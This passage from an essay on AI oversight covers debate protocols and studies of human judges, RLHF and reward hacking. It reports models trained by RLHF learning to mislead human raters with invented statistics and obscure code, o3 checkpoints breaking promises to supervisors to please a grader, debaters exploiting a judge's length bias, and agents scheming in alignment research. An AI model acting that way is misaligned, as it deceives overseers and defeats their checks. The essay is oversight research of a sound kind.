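however Bob plays, where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. And for any strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to roughly that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. So if the conditions hold on nearly all questions, and Bob plays his best reply to whatever she does, Alice does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

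One condition is that Alice can answer the subclaims she puts forward, and the other is that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most some small chance ε of flipping from its true answer, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of flipping. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies find this. At least 17 of the 66 would have to flip to overturn her claim, so ρ is about 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10, and a proof with a thousand such steps has a ρ of 1,000. An honest Alice needs stability because Bob can answer ten true subclaims exactly as he answered nine true ones and a false one.

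If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader admired the mathematics but said it didn't deal with Barnes and Christiano's examples. They argued that anyone can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was always in accepting the honest ones. That seems right for long chains of reasoning. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest demanding proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for fuzzier claims, so the layman could leave the Poincaré conjecture to a proof checker.

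Bob's side has limits too. The bound on the computation he needs includes a factor that rises from 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers at every step, so nobody can run the procedure, and training would have to find him some other way. The 2025 version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 revision.

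The same three, with Brown-Cohen, have since simplified the scheme. In the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most. With the 66 studies, a single random pick would expose a lie about one time in four. If Alice had claimed a bare majority of 50 out of 99, one bad study could overturn it and Bob might have to check them all, so the rules forbid such arguments. When the debate goes three levels deep and ρ is 4, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each run. About 190 runs would catch her with 95% probability, whereas the full tree of subclaims could have nearly a million endpoints.

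The new protocol makes honesty the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whereas the 2025 protocol guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on fragile arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Both protocols assume the human's judgements are true, so neither protocol's proof covers a judge who shares a common misconception.

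### People as the standard

In a shorter reply, one commenter suggested that RLHF gives an AI about the same level of outer alignment that humans have, and that this "isn't close to good enough even for ourselves". In the commenter's view, people have more inner alignment, of an old kind which comes from genes that make members of the species friendly to one another. The commenter gave no evidence and called the terms blurry. If the comparison holds, it weakens the case for RLHF, because people who learn from approval start with a friendliness that an AI may lack.

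Human standards had also come up in the exchange that led to the post. *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts*, a list of opinions by someone who had studied alignment theory for a couple of months, called IDA and possibly RLHF "at least plausible solutions to outer alignment". Steiner disagreed, citing how people behave in bureaucracies and how they can be deceived.

The author replied that bureaucracies are mostly misaligned because the people in them are, and that a bureaucracy of perfectly aligned people would be well aligned. This has some force for IDA, where the "staff" are copies of one person and have less reason to work against each other. But it covers only motives, not errors such as those from blind spots that the copies share.

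The author conceded more on RLHF, agreeing that it was obviously "not a solution in the limit" but finding it not extremely implausible that it was "outer aligned enough to work". This again replaces Steiner's standard with a lower one, though other entries in the list partly explain what "enough" means. The author expected the first human-level systems to stay at or slightly above human level for at least two months, and hoped that people could use them to align their successors. RLHF would have to work only for that period, while researchers inspected the systems' internals. The author still put the chance of doom at around 45%, so this view did not much resemble the fresh optimism that Steiner went on to describe in Take 9.

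The post's best-documented use is in *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, which lists twenty numbered problems after an opening "problem 0". The *Compendium* quotes Steiner under number 6, "Incentivize deception", in a group of problems that its author expects to become more noticeable. The other half of his argument, that people make systematic errors, is number 10, with a quotation from someone else. Steiner's conclusion needs both halves, which a reader could miss because the entries are separate. The *Compendium* also borrows a distinction from the researcher known as Davidad, between RLHF as the whole plan and RLHF as one building block in a larger plan, and offers its list as the problems that the larger plan should address. Steiner presented his objection as a reason to give up the objective, while the *Compendium* treats it as a problem to be worked on by people who might keep the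 objective.

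## What later work shows about supervisors' errors

Steiner cited five years of politics as evidence that people make systematic errors. Researchers have since tested how well people judge whether an AI's answer is right, which is much closer to a rater's job.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, applied RLHF to both, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more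 for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

RLHF raised the share of outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct.

| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
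| Questions; general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than chance. The trained model had learned to invent authoritative-sounding statistics and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programs became harder to read and passed the tests that people thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model improved at the task and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, as Steiner's argument predicts.

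The models were small even for 2024, and the reward for programs only imitated human raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The time limits also matter, since people given an afternoon would presumably catch more errors. But paid raters seldom get that long, and WebGPT's raters also spent about ten minutes on a comparison.

A model can pick up persuasive habits without any notion of a rater. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models also come to act on their beliefs about whatever is scoring them. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented memos, articles and manuals in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants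 honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty broke it 9% of the time. At an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief about the grader had therefore grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Results were similar in a test where the model was tempted to falsify regulatory reports.

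This bears on the objection under Take 13 that trained models don't try to get the highest score available. At least one model became much more responsive to what it thought would score well, even when this went against its developer's stated wishes. The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The grader was also automated. Still, a model that aims at its grader's approval has a reason to exploit any error it knows the grader makes, whether the grader is a program or a person.

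### Helping people check

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked at whether simple forms of assistance help people catch a model's mistakes. They began with an influential 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. In the transcripts for factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that gives good scores without anyone detecting an error. The transcripts don't prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

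In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time. Another group, who also read a short AI-written argument for each option, scored 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's own score.

For the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better pay. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

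GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 75%. Neither group did better than that after about sixteen hours of research per person. The group with research guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Researching a question made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, confused by a legal question, wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The guidance didn't help much with this. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

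Confirmation bias is the kind of systematic error Steiner's argument depends on, because it pushes people towards whatever the model has said. But Recchia and colleagues tested two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, with lay judges and models that are now old. They say their results reveal little about stronger methods, such as debate over several turns.

### Debate with human judges

Those freelancers had no opponent with a reason to find the evidence against an answer, and debate should supply one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI systems could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and human judges did better than AI ones. Optimising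 the debaters to be more persuasive also made judges more accurate, which is some evidence against Steiner's description of debate as an attempt to hack the judge. But these judges mainly lacked information, which a debater could supply, and a judge who already holds a false belief presents a different problem.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people do hold such beliefs. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before. Sceptics also improved with debate, but its advantage over consultancy for them was small enough to be due to chance.

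Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people across five set-ups. The questions concerned little-known science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group had more room to improve, and with fewer than a hundred people in each of these two groups, the final gap of nine points might be due to chance. Accuracy of 57.6% on two-option questions would still leave many errors in the training signal.

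Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining several judges' verdicts after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This supports the suggestion by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that developers could use several judges. But voting can only remove errors that the judges don't share. In panels of copies of one AI model, a majority with the same false belief usually won the vote, and adding more copies didn't help.

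Results from AI judges also gave some support to the worry about belief bias. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false and raised it from 91.4% to 93.4% if the belief was true. In both cases, debate moved the model towards the belief it started with. This pattern doesn't hold for all AI judges, since debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with a false belief.

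### The missing comparison

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, in its summary of earlier work, a weakness that all these experiments share. Debate did better than consultancy when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted the consultant completely would score 50%. Real models choose their own answers, and a judge who completely trusted a model that was right 75% of the time would score 75%. Consultancy in which the model chooses its own answer is called open consultancy, and it is a harder comparison for debate.

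The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the difference matters. Their judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If a consultant were right with probability p, and judges reacted to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. A consultant that was right more often than that would beat debate on average, even though people would still believe most of its mistakes. Judges might react differently to a model that had picked its own side, probably by trusting it more.

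Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues didn't test open consultancy, since both assigned the consultant its side. The case for debate with human judges therefore rests on debate beating an adviser that is wrong far more often than a good model would be. Those results are still useful evidence about deceptive advisers, which oversight most needs to catch.

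### Debate as a training method

Steiner's argument is about what happens when an AI trains against its judge. Most debate experiments don't include such training, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution first, the judge's reliability stayed about the same. Accuracy held up as training continued, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

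The critic needed a word limit. Without one, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training would probably end in the players exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. The restriction was possible here because the researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with known answers and see what had gone wrong. So an opponent can protect a judge from some of its systematic errors, as the designers of debate hoped, but can also exploit others. No human judges took part.

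### Judges who are wrong about an unknown 1%

Better experiments could show how often judges err, but a theory of debate also has to account for the errors that remain. The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved for prover-estimator debate doesn't cover these errors. In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a protocol that allows for human errors on up to a fraction ε of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

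Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob picks at most a fraction ε of all the questions, and whenever the judge is asked one of them, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever questions and answers Bob chooses.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If Alice's claim is false and looks true only because people get 60 of those questions wrong, Bob can correct all 60 and she loses. If her claim is true but depends on a chain of five answers, Bob can falsify one of them and she still loses. An argument that needs only a majority of 201 supporting answers would survive, since Bob can overturn 100 and 101 would remain. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims that changing a few answers can defeat, in order to reject false claims that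 rest on human error.

The 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted, and debaters influence which questions come up. Trained debaters might steer nearly every debate towards the 100 questions that people get wrong. People would still be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but the judge would be wrong about most of what it heard in debates. If the limit on Bob applies to ordinary questions, he can rewrite almost every answer that matters, and even a sound argument loses. If it applies to the questions that debates raise, he can fix only one answer in a hundred when most of them need fixing. Irving acknowledged the problem. He noted that developers could at least find out which questions their trained debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people answer 99% of them correctly.

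Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes produce better answers. Comparing the judge's answers with theirs would give some idea of the error rate, if researchers also knew how often each question comes up. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how cautious the system can be while remaining useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

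Another objection in the discussion was that Bob may not need many rewrites. If only a few dozen of the 10,000 answers bear on a claim, he can change all of them and stay well within his limit. Alice could then win only by establishing the claim without the judge's help. This seems a serious restriction for specialised questions, where few other judgements are relevant.

### When AI does the alignment research

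Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving made a closely related argument in 2026 about plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents. Under such a plan, each generation of agents would gather evidence on whether the next one was scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents would then combine the evidence into an overall estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the work.

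One of their reasons is the same as Steiner's. If agents train on human approval, the errors that remain in their research will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future model takes judgement, and reviewers may share a mistake in such judgements. Human researchers make these mistakes too, as physicists did when they accepted for decades that light travelled through an invisible aether. Later experiments exposed that error. Alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct theirs, because the experiment that exposes an overly optimistic estimate could be the release of a dangerous system. This directly challenges the commenter under Take 9 who expected people to fix failures by iteration.

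They also worry that separate studies may be wrong for the same reason. If ten studies each had a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, and their errors were independent, all ten would clear it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten relied on the same assumption, which had a 5% chance of being false, and would all clear the model if it were, the risk would be at least 5%. Agents that share training data and methods are especially likely to produce studies with hidden assumptions in common.

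Debate may not solve either problem. It can break a large judgement into smaller ones, but experts will still disagree about some of those. It also works best when the parts combine by deduction, so that finding one false step is enough to reject the argument. With the ten studies, every step might be sound on its own and the mistake might be treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up the question is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

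Their case is mostly theoretical, and they accept that people can easily catch many of the errors in current AI research. They propose testing whether oversight methods help with errors that are harder to catch, using problems that experts can grade but the judges can't, and finished research projects whose results the AI agents haven't seen.
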